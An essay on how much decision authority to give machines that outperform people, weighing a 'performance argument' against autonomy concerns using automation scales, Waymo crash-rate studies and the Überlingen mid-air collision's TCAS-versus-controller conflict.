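# Human autonomy and machine autonomy: how much decision-making to hand to machines that outperform people

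## The question and its terms

Human autonomy means governing one's own life by one's own reasons and values. Machine autonomy is a machine's ability to carry out a task without human intervention. Both are involved whenever a machine takes over a decision that a person used to make, as when an autopilot holds an aircraft's altitude, a phone picks the route to the airport, or a car brakes before its driver has seen a cyclist. Engineers, regulators and philosophers have argued for decades over how many such decisions to hand over, and under what conditions.

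Much of that debate rests on an inference: the machine does the task better than people, so it should make the task's decisions. We call this the performance argument. Engineers have long divided work in a similar way, by listing what people and machines are each good at. Thomas Sheridan's textbook *Modeling Human–System Interaction* includes one such list, in which people are better at inductive reasoning and exercising judgment, and machines are better at deductive reasoning and responding quickly to control signals. Anyone who divides work this way will hand more of it to machines each time they improve, and the list gives no reason to stop.

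### The performance argument, premise by premise

In its short form the argument runs:

1. The machine does the task better than people do.
2. Whoever does a task better should make its decisions.
3. Therefore the machine should make the task's decisions.

Premise 2 is false as it stands. Chess programs play better than any human, and it doesn't follow that a program should choose the moves in a game between two friends, who sat down in order to choose moves. A version with a chance of being sound has to say more:

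1. People agree on what the task is for.
2. There is a fair measure of how well anyone does it, one that counts everything the goal includes and compares machine and people under the same conditions.
3. By that measure the machine deciding alone does better than people deciding, including people who have the machine's advice.
4. Nobody has a separate reason to make the decision, a reason that would hold even if they decided worse.
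5. Therefore the machine should make the task's decisions.

The clause about advice in premise 3 addresses a gap that the short form hides. Decision authority is the standing to settle what happens, as distinct from advising on it or carrying it out. A machine that outperforms every unaided person might still do the most good as an adviser, while a person makes the final decision. To justify giving the machine decision authority, one has to show by experiment that leaving the final decision to a person makes the result worse.

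### One journey, four decisions

Suppose a woman drives across town to have lunch with her brother. The trip involves at least four decisions: where to go, which route to take, how fast to drive, and whether to brake hard when something runs into the road.

Emergency braking is the easiest case for handing a decision to a machine. In many newer cars the driver can brake at any time, and an automatic system brakes if she hasn't. Nobody on the road wants a collision, so hardly anyone would dispute the goal. Engineers can measure crashes, impact speeds and false alarms, including those in which a car brakes suddenly for a plastic bag and is hit from behind. At 50 km/h a car travels about 14 metres each second, so a system that reacts a second sooner than the driver starts braking about 14 metres earlier. It doesn't matter to her whether she pressed the pedal herself. If fair tests show that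 the machine does better, the performance argument succeeds.

Speed is a less clear-cut case. The driver currently chooses it, within the legal limit, and cruise control only holds the speed she picked. Driving faster saves her time but puts the pedestrians she passes at more risk. A machine can hold a speed more steadily than she can, and it can calculate the speed that minimises a weighted total of delay, fuel use and danger. But someone has to choose the weights first, and pedestrians would choose different ones from people in a hurry. Until they settle the weights, "better at choosing the speed" has no definite meaning, and speed limits settle them only in part.

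She probably lets her phone suggest the route and mostly follows it. If she wants to arrive as early as possible, the phone's choice should usually be better than hers, since it has traffic data from roads she can't see. But she may prefer the road along the river, or dislike motorways. The phone can optimise for that too once she has told it, because the standard for judging a route depends on what she wants.

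She also picks the destination, and here it is hard to say what "better" could mean. In *When Should Machines Make Decisions?*, an article for the Future of Life Institute, a think tank, Conn (2017) imagines a car that works out that its owner wants to eat or to shop. Suppose such a car could predict very accurately which restaurant she would rate highest. If she wants the lunch she would rate highest, she has set the aim of the trip and the car has found a means to it. If she wants to see her brother, who lives above a bad café, the car has done well by a measure that isn't hers. A richer measure, such as health or lifelong happiness, has the same problem, because it ranks destinations for her only once she has adopted it, and adopting it is the decision in question. The car's braking record, however good, doesn't help settle that decision. The car can still correct her facts, for instance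 by telling her that the café is shut on Mondays.

If there are objective facts about well-being, a measure can be right whether or not she adopts it. Even if this is true, it supports only the first two premises. The fact that the lunch is hers to choose is a separate reason of the kind premise 4 rules out, and the philosophers John Stuart Mill and Joseph Raz both gave grounds for taking such reasons seriously.

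### Two meanings of "autonomy"

Human autonomy and machine autonomy are different things, though the shared word can make a driver and her car seem like rivals for a single quantity. In *The age of machine autonomy?*, Bächle observes that engineers use the term in a fairly narrow technical sense, roughly the ability to find patterns in unfamiliar data and adapt to situations that nobody programmed step by step, while philosophers start from the human being and from ideas such as free will. He also distinguishes self-sufficiency, the capability to look after oneself, from self-directedness, or freedom from outside control. A driverless taxi is quite self-sufficient on the streets it serves, but its passenger still directs it.

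In *Autonomy*, a handbook chapter on the ethics of AI, Wheeler considers what a machine would need to be autonomous in the human sense. The chapter starts from the philosopher Margaret Boden's analysis, in which autonomy comes in degrees along three dimensions: how far an agent's own experience has shaped the mechanisms that direct its behaviour, how far those mechanisms arose within the agent instead of coming from an outside designer, and how far the agent can reflect on them and change them. Wheeler thinks an agent could rank high on all three and still not be fully autonomous, because it must also arrive at its own life-plan and revise that plan as it learns. Self-driving cars are autonomous only in the milder sense that people give them significant control within some domain.

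SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2018), the standard vocabulary for automated driving, advises against using the word "autonomous" at all. It calls the word a misnomer because even the most advanced driving systems run on algorithms and obey their users' commands.

A machine's autonomy does not imply that it has values or rights, so the case for letting it decide has to rest on what people gain or lose. Giving a machine more autonomy can also give its owner more. SAE International notes that, for someone who is unable to drive, only a car that can drive itself everywhere would meet all the needs that an ordinary car meets for other people.

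### Delegating and ceding

Delegating a decision means handing it over while keeping the power and the ability to take it back, whereas ceding it means handing it over without keeping that power or that ability. (Wheeler uses "ceding" more loosely, for any large transfer of control.) A law or a design choice can remove the power, as when a manufacturer leaves out the steering wheel. People can also lose the ability while formally keeping the power. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist whom Conn interviewed, gave the example of algorithmic trading, which moves too fast for people to respond in time.

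Automatic emergency braking shows that a person can both delegate and cede a decision under the same arrangement. In many cars the driver can switch the system off before she sets out, so over a month she has delegated the decision to brake. But she has ceded it in the half-second before impact, when she has no time to reconsider.

Ceding control need not be a defeat if people choose to do it. Tennis players choose to let a coin or a spun racquet settle who serves, and Wheeler describes giving up control on purpose, to get a result one wants, as a kind of "meta-autonomy". Under one of the Asilomar AI Principles, the list that Conn's article comments on, humans should likewise choose how and whether to delegate decisions to AI, in pursuit of objectives that humans have chosen. The psychologist Joshua Greene told Conn that it was unclear to him what would violate this principle, since people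 build the machines and so have in some sense delegated whatever the machines decide. The distinction between delegating and ceding suggests that people violate the principle when, without having chosen to, they lose the ability to take a decision back.

### Scales of automation

Popular talk once treated a system as either automated or not. Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank offered a scale instead. It comes from Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, a report on remote-controlled underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms. Each step on it is a level of automation. The scale is best known in the later wording of Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, which runs roughly as follows:

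1. The computer gives no help, and the person decides and does everything.
2. It lays out all the options.
3. It narrows them to a few.
4. It recommends one.
5. It carries out its recommendation if the person approves.
6. It gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts.
7. It acts, and always reports afterwards.
8. It acts, and reports only if the person asks.
9. It acts, and reports only if it decides to.
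10. It decides everything and ignores the person.

The large change comes between step 5, where the machine acts only if the person approves, and step 6, where it acts unless she vetoes the action in time. Steps 9 and 10 come close to ceding by definition, because a person can't reverse a decision she never learns of. The scale includes no advice on which step to choose, and Sheridan points out in his textbook that he and Verplank never meant it as design guidance.

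The decisions on her trip are at different steps, so no single step can usefully describe how automated the car is. Choosing the destination is at step 1, or step 3 if she looks up restaurants. A phone that recommends one route is at step 4, and one that switches to a faster road unless she taps to refuse is at step 6. Emergency braking is at step 7 if the car brakes and then shows a warning on the dashboard.

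The same holds inside a single decision, which Parasuraman and colleagues divide into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing what to do, and acting. Designers can automate each stage to a different degree. A collision warning automates the first two and leaves the driver to choose and to brake, while automatic braking takes over all four. If her phone collected and ranked reviews of possible destinations, and a driverless car took her to the one she chose, she would have handed over three of the four stages but kept the decision authority.

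Bächle gives a reason for caution about this division of labour. If a system has already selected the options, how far does the choice among them express the person's own intentions? She can't easily choose a restaurant that the phone never lists. Whoever gathers and sorts the information has some influence over the decision, even without any authority over it.

### The SAE driving levels

For cars, regulators and manufacturers mostly use SAE International's six levels of automation, which are based on how the driving is divided between person and system. Systems at Level 3 and above can do all of the driving, but all except Level 5 are limited to an operating domain, meaning the places and conditions their makers designed them for.

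| Level | Steering and speed | Watching the road and responding | Taking over when the system can't continue | Operating domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, no automation | Driver | Driver | Driver | Not applicable |
| 1, driver assistance | Driver and system share | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 2, partial | System | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 3, conditional | System | System | A person who stays ready | Limited |
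| 4, high | System | System | System | Limited |
| 5, full | System | System | System | Unlimited |

The most important boundary for the person in the driver's seat is between Levels 2 and 3. *Driving Automation Definitions*, a plain-language guide from Newly Possible, says, "If you're expected to pay attention, you're still driving".

The levels describe roles rather than quality. Manufacturers assign a level based on what they designed a feature to do, and SAE International warns that Level 4 is not "better" than Level 3 or Level 2. Airport shuttles on enclosed tracks have met the definition of Level 4 for decades because their domain is so simple. A high level is therefore not evidence that a machine outperforms people.

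The levels cover only some of the decisions made on a journey. Choosing a speed is part of what SAE International calls the dynamic driving task, the moment-to-moment work of operating a vehicle in traffic. Choosing destinations and waypoints is a strategic matter outside that task, so even a Level 5 car needs someone to choose where it goes. The route is a borderline case, because the car finds its own way once it has a destination. The 2021 edition of SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions* leaves automatic emergency braking off the scale because it intervenes only for a moment. An ordinary car with this feature can therefore make the most urgent decision of the trip in its driver's place and still be classed as Level 0.

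The standard also shows where delegating starts to become ceding. In the 2018 edition, systems at Levels 1 to 3 disengage as soon as the driver asks. Systems at Levels 4 and 5 may delay, for example in the middle of a tight curve, where a sudden handover could cause a crash. In some vehicles without driver controls, a passenger may be able to intervene only by pulling an emergency lever that makes the car stop itself safely. She has delegated the trip, because she can still end it, but she has ceded the driving, because she can't take it over.

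### Why aircraft and cars

Aviation and driving are the reference cases for these questions because both have long records of accidents and of authority shifting between people and machines. Investigators publish detailed findings on aircraft accidents, including what the crew and the automation each did. According to SKYbrary, an aviation-safety library, pilots, air traffic controllers and human-factors specialists have debated for years whether turning the human into a supervisor of automation creates dangers. Police record very large numbers of road crashes, and a separate record for driverless taxis has begun to build up.

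Both fields also suit the performance argument. Passengers, pilots, drivers and pedestrians all want to arrive alive, so people mostly agree on the goal, and much of the measurement consists of counting crashes. Any problems the argument has in these fields will be worse for decisions whose goals people dispute.

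## What it means to outperform people, and how it is measured

The oldest systematic comparison of human and mechanical judgment comes from psychology. In *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), Paul Meehl compared clinicians' forecasts about people with forecasts from statistical formulas, which were mostly simple equations.

In a typical comparison, researchers collect cases whose outcomes they can check, such as whether a patient relapsed. An expert reads each file, perhaps discusses it with colleagues, and predicts the outcome. A formula also predicts it by combining facts about the case according to a fixed rule. The researchers then count which was right more often. Grove and Meehl reviewed 136 studies in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*. They found that the formula was almost always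 as good as the expert or better. Grove, Zald and colleagues measured the difference in *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (2000), a meta-analysis of studies on health and behaviour. On average, the formulas were about 10% more accurate, and they did substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis. Experts rarely did better, so most of the other studies must have been close to ties.

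When a formula and an expert are equally accurate, the formula is still preferable if experts are expensive. But earlier reviews, as Kuncel (2013) summarises them, suggest that people are good at collecting information and less good at combining it. The evidence therefore mainly supports automating analysis, one of the four stages that Parasuraman and colleagues distinguished, and people are still needed to collect information, for example by interviewing the patient.

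These comparisons are fair because the expert and the formula predict the same outcomes for the same people. A person and a computer can't both drive the same trip in identical conditions, so researchers have to compare crash rates from different trips. Most of the difficulty is in making the trips and the crashes comparable.

### Waymo's own figures

The best current case for a machine that outperforms people is the driverless taxi run in several American cities by Waymo, Google's sister company. Waymo says its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver on board by the end of June 2026, up from 170.7 million six months earlier, so more than a third of the record comes from those six months. The cars can ask a human agent for information in unusual situations, so the record reflects their driving with that help available.

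Waymo calculates that its cars had 82% fewer crashes with any reported injury than human drivers would have had over the same distance, and 95% fewer with a serious injury or a death. It counts every such crash in which something touched one of its cars, whoever was at fault.

Waymo estimates the human crash rate from police crash records and mileage data for the counties where it operates, counting only passenger vehicles on roads other than freeways. The US road-safety regulator has published an estimate that about 32% of injury crashes go unreported to the police, so Waymo raises the human injury rate to account for them. Dense districts also have more crashes per mile than quiet ones, so Waymo weights the human rate towards the districts where its own cars drive most.

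Both adjustments are reasonable, but they affect the result. Without the correction for unreported crashes, the 82% would be about 74%. Waymo makes no such correction for serious injuries, which probably makes the human drivers look slightly safer than they are.

### An independent count

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American car insurers, published its own comparison in July 2026. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) used crashes from 2021 to 2024, when Waymo had driven about 50 million miles without a driver.

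The researchers had to deal with two very different standards of reporting. Until June 2025, federal rules made companies report almost any contact with a self-driving car, while people leave more than half of all crashes unreported. The researchers started with 1,692 company reports and removed duplicates, which left 977 incidents. They kept 736 of these after dropping those that happened off public roads, those in which a human was driving, and those that weren't really crashes, such as a car scraping its underside on the way into a parking lot.

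Three researchers read the description of each incident and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police if the car had been an ordinary one. The answer was yes if an airbag had gone off, and probably no if somebody complained of pain but then left the scene. Two of the three had to agree, and all three discussed the cases where they didn't. Only 159 incidents passed, including doubtful ones, and 64 of these involved Waymo cars with no driver.

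Those 64 crashes amount to a rate of 1.28 per million miles. Human drivers on non-freeway roads in the same areas and years had a rate of 4.06, so Waymo's was 68% lower, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 60% to 75%. Its rate of injury crashes was 81% lower.

In principle, this result depends quite a lot on the researchers' judgment. Waymo's driverless cars had 372 of the 736 incidents. If all of them counted, Waymo's rate would be 83% higher than the human one, and if only the 25 clear cases counted, it would be 88% lower. The two rates would be equal if the researchers had wrongly dismissed 139 of the 308 Waymo incidents they judged too minor, or nearly half. Across all companies, the reports mention police involvement in only 16% of the incidents they dismissed. If the same share of Waymo's dismissed incidents should have counted, its rate would still be about 44% below the human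 one. It therefore seems safe to conclude that Waymo's rate is lower, though how much lower is uncertain.

Waymo's rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 3% higher according to the paper and 4% higher according to the institute's press release, *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). The Austin figure is based on two Waymo crashes. With one crash, the rate would have been about half the human rate.

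The two studies give widely different estimates of how dangerous human driving is in San Francisco. The table shows injury crashes per million miles. Waymo's columns run to June 2026, and its total includes Atlanta.

| City | Waymo cars, per Waymo | Human drivers, per Waymo | Waymo cars, per Teoh and colleagues | Human drivers, per Teoh and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 0.56 | 1.95 | 0.25 | 1.33 |
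| Los Angeles | 0.86 | 2.49 | 0.39 | 1.73 |
| San Francisco | 0.67 | 6.71 | 0.31 | 1.27 |
| Austin | 0.52 | 3.25 | 0 | 1.42 |
| All | 0.67 | 3.77 | 0.28 | 1.49 |

In Phoenix and Los Angeles, Waymo's correction for unreported crashes explains almost the whole gap between the two human crash rates. In San Francisco, the same correction would raise 1.27 only to about 1.9, far short of 6.71. The rest of the gap is probably due to geography, because Teoh and colleagues used the whole urbanised area, including suburbs, while Waymo weighted its benchmark towards the streets its taxis serve. If Waymo is right that those streets are much more dangerous, the 35% figure understates its advantage in the city. Because the two teams' estimates of the human crash rate in San Francisco differ by a factor of five, a percentage comparison is incomplete without its benchmark.

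Other differences remain. Nearly half of Waymo's 64 crashes happened on roads with limits of 25 mph or less, against 8% of the human crashes. Its cars may drive more on slow streets, but no one has the mileage by speed limit needed to check. The cars were also empty in 31 of the 64 crashes, so there were fewer people to injure. Waymo replies that crashes in which an airbag goes off are also down by 82%, and its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is on board.

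### Deaths and the statistics of rare events

People care most about deaths, but deaths are the hardest outcome to compare because they are so rare. American roads had 1.19 deaths per 100 million miles in 2024, according to federal figures cited in *Driverless Cars and Human Error* (Defant, 2026). At that rate, we would expect about 3.2 deaths in 271.3 million miles.

A fleet would have to drive about 252 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that its death rate was below the national rate of 1.19 per 100 million miles. If deaths happen independently and at a constant rate, the chance of seeing none is e^(−d), where d is the expected number. That chance falls to 5% when d is about 3.0, which is the number of deaths expected over 252 million miles at the national rate.

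Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation did the same calculation in *Driving to Safety* (2016) with the rate at the time, 1.09, and got 275 million miles. A hundred test cars driving day and night at 25 mph would have needed about 12.5 years to cover that distance, and Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not prove safety by test driving before release. Waymo's taxis covered about 100 million miles in the first half of 2026, so the company can now reach that distance, but only because it released the cars first.

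Waymo has passed 252 million miles, and Westword's *Self-driving Waymo involved in crash in Denver, police say not at fault* (2026) counted three fatal collisions involving its cars. It noted that nobody considered the Waymo at fault in any of them. In January 2025, a speeding car struck six vehicles lined up at a San Francisco traffic light, including an empty Waymo, and a passenger in another vehicle died (Highways News, *San Francisco*). In September 2025, a motorcyclist in Tempe, Arizona, hit the rear corner of a Waymo that was slowing to turn into a parking lot. Waymo's report to the regulator, reproduced in Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report*, says the impact threw him into the road. Another car then hit him, and he died. The third death came in August 2026, after the mileage count ends, when a driver in Dallas hit a man and threw him into a Waymo in the opposite lane (CBS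 News, *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo*, 2026).

So the comparison is between two actual deaths and 3.2 expected ones. If Waymo's true rate were the same as the national one, two or fewer deaths would still happen about 37% of the time. If the count stayed at two, the fleet would need a total of about 529 million miles to show with 95% confidence that its death rate is below the national one.

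The national rate is a poor match, however. It includes freeways and country roads, and it counts people killed per mile, while a fleet's record counts the fatal crashes its cars were in. A crash between two cars that kills one person counts as one death but two involvements. Data from Teoh and colleagues allow a closer comparison. On non-freeway roads in the four urban areas, human drivers had 4,895 involvements in fatal crashes over about 222 billion miles, or 2.2 per 100 million. At that rate, the expected number over Waymo's 271.3 million miles is about six. The chance of two or fewer is then about 6%, just above the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. The comparison is still rough, since the human data end in 2024 and leave out Atlanta. It suggests that Waymo has a lower rate of fatal crashes but does not establish it. Waymo says it has too few miles to test fatalities separately.

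The evidence on serious injuries is firmer. Waymo's figures imply about three crashes that caused a serious injury or a death, compared with about 58 predicted by its benchmark. Chance can't plausibly explain a gap that large. Cars that avoid so many serious injuries probably avoid deaths too, though a machine could handle common dangers very well and a few rare ones very badly.

### The average driver and the careful one

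Human crash rates include crashes caused by drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers. A city that wants to know whether robotaxis will reduce injuries should compare them with those rates, because they describe the driving it has now. But a sober, attentive driver deciding whether to ride in one needs to know whether it drives better than she does.

Nobody has directly measured how Waymo's software compares with a careful driver. In some of its research, Waymo compares the software with a model of an unimpaired driver who is looking at the danger. It can't turn that model into a crash rate, because no one knows how many miles people drive in that state. Based on the IIHS figures, a careful driver would match Waymo by crashing a little less than a third as often as the average driver. That is hard to do, since other people cause some of a careful driver's crashes, but some drivers may manage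 it, and a law against manual driving would stop them from driving too.

Police judgments about fault offer indirect evidence. According to Boing Boing (2025), the broadcaster AZ Family reviewed 71 police reports on Waymo crashes around Phoenix, and officers had found the Waymo not at fault in 87% of them. In *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026), the newsletter Understanding AI reviewed 78 crashes from August 2025 to March 2026 that injured someone or set off an airbag. In 48 of them, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind.

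Judging crashes by who was at fault can mislead, because a car that brakes needlessly may cause a crash that the police blame on the driver behind. After a Denver crash in August 2026, two drivers complained that a Waymo had stopped for nothing, while the company said it was yielding to a pedestrian. If Waymo cars often braked needlessly, they would be hit from behind more often than other cars. Teoh and colleagues found a rate 40% lower, with a margin of error that just includes no difference, so there is no sign that sudden braking cancels the safety benefit.

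A Waymo's collision with a child in Santa Monica in January 2026 shows how a comparison with a careful driver can mislead. The nine-year-old ran into the street from behind a parked vehicle near an elementary school. The car braked from about 17 mph to 6 mph before hitting the child, who had minor injuries. Waymo cited a peer-reviewed model in which a fully attentive human would have hit the child at about 14 mph, as Infobae reported in *Auto autónomo de Waymo choca en Los Ángeles y deja heridos* (2026). A car has more than five times as much energy at 14 mph as at 6 mph, so if the model is right, the machine prevented a much worse injury.

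But Understanding AI points out that the crash happened during the morning drop-off, about 40 feet from a zone where the limit was 15 mph. A careful driver who knew the school might have been going more slowly before the child appeared. Waymo's claim, as reported, covers only the braking, which is a separate decision from choosing a speed. Federal investigators opened inquiries into the crash.

### Outside the tested conditions

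Waymo's figures come from surface streets in five metropolitan areas that get little or no snow, so they aren't evidence of how its cars would perform on freeways or in a Minneapolis winter. The argument that a machine should make decisions because it outperforms people therefore has to succeed separately for each operating domain, and the machine also has to recognise where its domain ends.

In October 2025 a routing error sent a Waymo that was not qualified for freeways onto US 101, just south of the Golden Gate Bridge. It stopped in the right lane, where there was no shoulder. Four vehicles got past it, but after more than two minutes an SUV swerved around it and collided with a pickup truck, which broke through a railing and fell more than 15 feet onto the road below. Two people in the truck complained of back pain. The 82% figure cannot include this crash, because it happened on a freeway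 and nothing touched the Waymo.

Defant recounts that Waymo recalled 3,871 cars in 2026 after 13 incidents, none of them a crash, in which cars entered closed freeway work zones. California then barred the company from driverless freeway travel on the grounds that such travel was an immediate danger to public safety, according to Mondo's *Robotaksi završio na šinama, pa ubacio u rikverc i probio rampu*. Waymo went on carrying passengers on city streets. A regulator can consistently hold that the same car should make the driving decisions on city streets but not on freeways.

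### Faults that a whole fleet shares

An average crash rate doesn't show whether mistakes happen one at a time, as human drivers' mistakes mostly do, or all at once, as they can when cars run the same software. For example, each car in a fleet of 1,000 might break down on one day in 1,000. If the breakdowns are independent, about one car stops each day and a tow truck can deal with it. If a shared fault stops all the cars on the same day, once in 1,000 days, the average is the same, but the stopped cars block the way for ambulances.

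In early April 2026, cars belonging to Apollo Go, a Chinese robotaxi service, stopped all over Wuhan, some of them on freeways, and several crashes seem to have followed.

American drivers must stop for a school bus that has its stop arm out. Waymo's robotaxis in Austin and Atlanta drove past such buses because of a software fault that could make a car slow or stop and then continue. Waymo issued a recall, and officials in Austin reported further incidents after an earlier software update. A car that illegally passes a bus without hitting anyone doesn't add to the crash rate, so even a perfect comparison of crash rates would miss the fault until a car hit a child.

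Defant argues that shared software is also an advantage, because one correction can improve thousands of cars at once, while a human driver who passes a school bus may learn nothing. This is true if somebody checks that the correction works, and the Austin incidents show why checking matters.

Shared faults also make the rare-event calculation less reliable, because it assumes that deaths happen independently. If a fault appears only during a network failure or after a bad update, hundreds of millions of ordinary miles may not reveal it. The total mileage also combines many versions of the software, so a good record with past versions is only indirect evidence about the next one.

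### One company's record and the others'

These results don't show that self-driving cars in general are safer than human drivers. Teoh and colleagues could calculate a crash rate only for Waymo, because it was the only company that published the necessary mileage. Cruise, which General Motors owned, had 41 driverless crashes that met their standard, but nobody can tell whether that number is high or low without knowing how many miles its cars drove.

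Cruise had the same SAE level as Waymo, and it no longer runs driverless cars. It stopped running them in October 2023, after a human driver in San Francisco knocked a woman into the path of one of its cars. The car braked, but she ended up underneath it, and it then pulled over, dragging her about 20 feet. Waymo's software may make the opposite mistake. In November 2025 a teenager in Arizona got out of a moving Waymo, which braked, ran over his foot and stayed on it for more than eight minutes. Either pulling over or staying put can be right, depending on the crash, and a company's good average doesn't show that its software can distinguish between those cases.

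Other operators disclose even less. Understanding AI found that Tesla blacks out the descriptions in its crash reports to the regulator. Apollo Go announced in February 2026 that it had passed 118 million driverless miles, more than twice the distance in the IIHS study, but the Chinese government publishes no crash data to compare with that mileage.

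## Who has the last word in the cockpit

A good safety record does not settle whether the machine or the person should have final authority when they disagree. Aircraft designers and regulators have sometimes given that authority to the machine and sometimes to the pilot.

### TCAS: the machine orders and the pilot flies

The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System, or TCAS, is a last defence against mid-air collisions when air traffic control has failed to keep two aircraft apart. Once a second it queries the transponders of nearby aircraft, which reply with their altitude, and it calculates their distance from the delay before each reply. If another aircraft is likely to pass too close, TCAS first calls out "traffic, traffic". If the danger persists, it issues a resolution advisory, an order to climb or descend at a stated rate, 15 to 35 seconds before the closest approach. When both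 aircraft carry TCAS, the two units coordinate so that one crew hears "climb" and the other "descend".

TCAS never moves the controls. The pilot switches off the autopilot and flies the manoeuvre. The training objectives in *ACAS Provisions and Operational Procedures*, a 2002 letter from ICAO, the UN's civil aviation agency, to its member states, give the pilot five seconds to begin. TCAS is only at step 4 of Sheridan and Verplank's scale, where the machine recommends one course of action, so any authority it has must come from a rule.

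The case for such a rule is that TCAS has better data than controllers or pilots do. According to a safety bulletin from EUROCONTROL (2002), the European air traffic agency, a controller's radar updates every 4 to 10 seconds in steps of 100 feet, and the altitude it shows for a climbing or descending aircraft can be off by 500 feet. TCAS updates every second, in steps of 25 feet for aircraft with newer transponders. The controller also has to notice the conflict, devise a solution and relay it to the pilots on a busy radio frequency. Pilots looking out of the window at night do worse still, because they can see almost nothing that would help them judge another aircraft's height or distance.

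### Yaizu and Überlingen

On 31 January 2001 a Japan Airlines Boeing 747 was climbing near Yaizu, Japan, towards the path of a DC-10 cruising at 37,000 feet. The controller saw the conflict late, mixed up the two flight numbers, according to Dawn, and told the 747 to descend. At the same moment the collision-avoidance system, TCAS, instructed the 747 to climb and the DC-10 to descend. The 747's pilot could see the DC-10 and believed that the controller had taken it into account, so he descended, and the DC-10's crew followed TCAS and descended too.

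According to ACAS II Bulletin's *Near collision over Yaizu* (2022), the 747 passed an estimated 130 feet below the DC-10 about 36 seconds later. Earlier accounts put the gap at 10 metres. The two aircraft were carrying 677 people, and the last-second manoeuvres injured 100 people on the 747. If the 747's crew had followed the order to climb, the plane would have been at 37,800 feet by then, well above the descending DC-10.

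Seventeen months later two crews received the same kind of contradictory orders, and everyone on both aircraft died. On the night of 1 July 2002 a Russian Tupolev with 69 people on board and a Boeing 757 freighter with two were both at 36,000 feet near Überlingen in southern Germany, on crossing paths. One controller in Zurich was handling both, alone at two workstations, while his colleague rested. Maintenance work had disabled the visual collision warning on his radar, and a faulty telephone line was holding up his work on a third aircraft. BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), by Germany's accident investigators, gives the sequence, here in seconds before the collision:

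- 50: TCAS calls "traffic, traffic" in both cockpits.
- 43: The controller starts telling the Tupolev to descend quickly.
- 36: As he finishes, TCAS orders the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend. Both crews start down.
- 33: A copilot with no assigned duties on the Tupolev points out that TCAS is ordering a climb. The instructor in command replies, "He is guiding us down".
- 29: The controller repeats his instruction.
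- 22: TCAS orders the Boeing to descend faster, and its crew complies.
- 13: The Boeing's crew reports a "TCAS descent". The controller is busy with the third aircraft and doesn't hear it.
- 8: TCAS orders the Tupolev to climb faster.

The two aircraft collided at 34,890 feet. The controller had told the Tupolev's crew that the other aircraft was at 36,000 feet, because his screen had not yet shown its descent. He had also told them it was on their right, when it was on their left.

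The Tupolev didn't need to climb to avoid the collision. By a rough calculation, if it had stayed level, the Boeing would have passed about 700 feet below it by descending at the rate TCAS first ordered. TCAS could have reversed its orders only if the aircraft had been more than 100 feet apart in the new direction, but they descended almost together.

Because TCAS units coordinate their advisories, obeying them only sometimes is particularly dangerous. According to training objectives circulated by ICAO, a pilot who ignores an advisory can leave the other aircraft worse protected than if his own had no TCAS, because the other unit has fewer manoeuvres left to choose from. This kind of evidence supports the performance argument because it shows that letting people reject the machine's advice can make the result worse.

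The other encounters that EUROCONTROL described fit this account. In one, an A321 crew followed a controller's instruction to descend when TCAS had ordered a climb, and passed a 737 with 100 feet of vertical separation. In another, both crews followed TCAS against their controllers' instructions and ended up 1,020 feet apart. EUROCONTROL chose its seven examples to persuade pilots to comply with TCAS, so they illustrate how disobeying it goes wrong but can't be used to estimate how often complying helps.

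### What the rules required before and after

Soon after the collision, European and Russian officials disagreed over whether the Tupolev's crew had broken a rule. DW's *Air Traffic Review Exposes Fatal Flaws* (2002) quoted John Law of EUROCONTROL, who cited ICAO guidance from 1997 that pilots should follow the TCAS advisory. Yuri Tarshin of the Russian transport ministry replied that no document gave TCAS priority and that the decision belonged to the captain.

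Each had a point. Before July 2002, ICAO's documents contained the following:

- The Rules of the Air allowed pilots to depart from normal right-of-way rules to follow an advisory, but didn't order them to follow it.
- The operating procedures for pilots described TCAS as an aid and preserved the captain's "best judgement and full authority".
- Technical guidance warned that pilots must avoid manoeuvres opposite to an advisory.
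- The 1997 training objectives told pilots that, if an advisory and a controller's instruction conflicted, they "should follow the RA", meaning the resolution advisory.
- A rule for controllers forbade them to redirect an aircraft once its pilot had reported following an advisory. It couldn't help at Überlingen, where the controller never heard such a report.

The guidance therefore favoured TCAS, but there was no binding rule. ICAO acknowledged in its *Historical and Future Role of the Airborne Collision Avoidance System (ACAS)* (2003) that before 2003 none of its provisions required pilots to follow an advisory over a conflicting instruction.

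The BFU found that the Tupolev's flight manual ranked controllers' instructions above TCAS but also prohibited any manoeuvre opposite to a TCAS advisory. A crew told to descend by the controller and to climb by TCAS could not comply with both passages. FlightGlobal was therefore only partly right when it reported that Russian procedure put the controller first while European procedure put TCAS first, and concluded that both crews had followed their own countries' rules.

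In August 2002 ICAO wrote to its members asking them to stress compliance with TCAS, and in May 2003 it amended its *Procedures for Air Navigation Services*. The amended procedures require pilots to follow an advisory immediately, even if a controller has told them to do something else, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. Pilots must never manoeuvre in the opposite direction to the advisory. Flight Safety Foundation's *Bracing the Last Line of Defense Against Midair Collisions* (2004) dates the amendment to November 2003, but ICAO's *Airborne Collision Avoidance System II (ACAS II)* (2003) gives that as the date when a related requirement for airlines' operations manuals took effect.

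The new text formally places TCAS above the controller, but still leaves the captain full authority to use his best judgement and overrule both. The BFU thought it correct in principle to leave the pilot that power, but added that he "has no better basis for his decision than TCAS can give". The pilot needs the power to overrule TCAS for dangers it is not designed to handle. For example, warnings of a stall, wind shear or the ground take precedence over TCAS.

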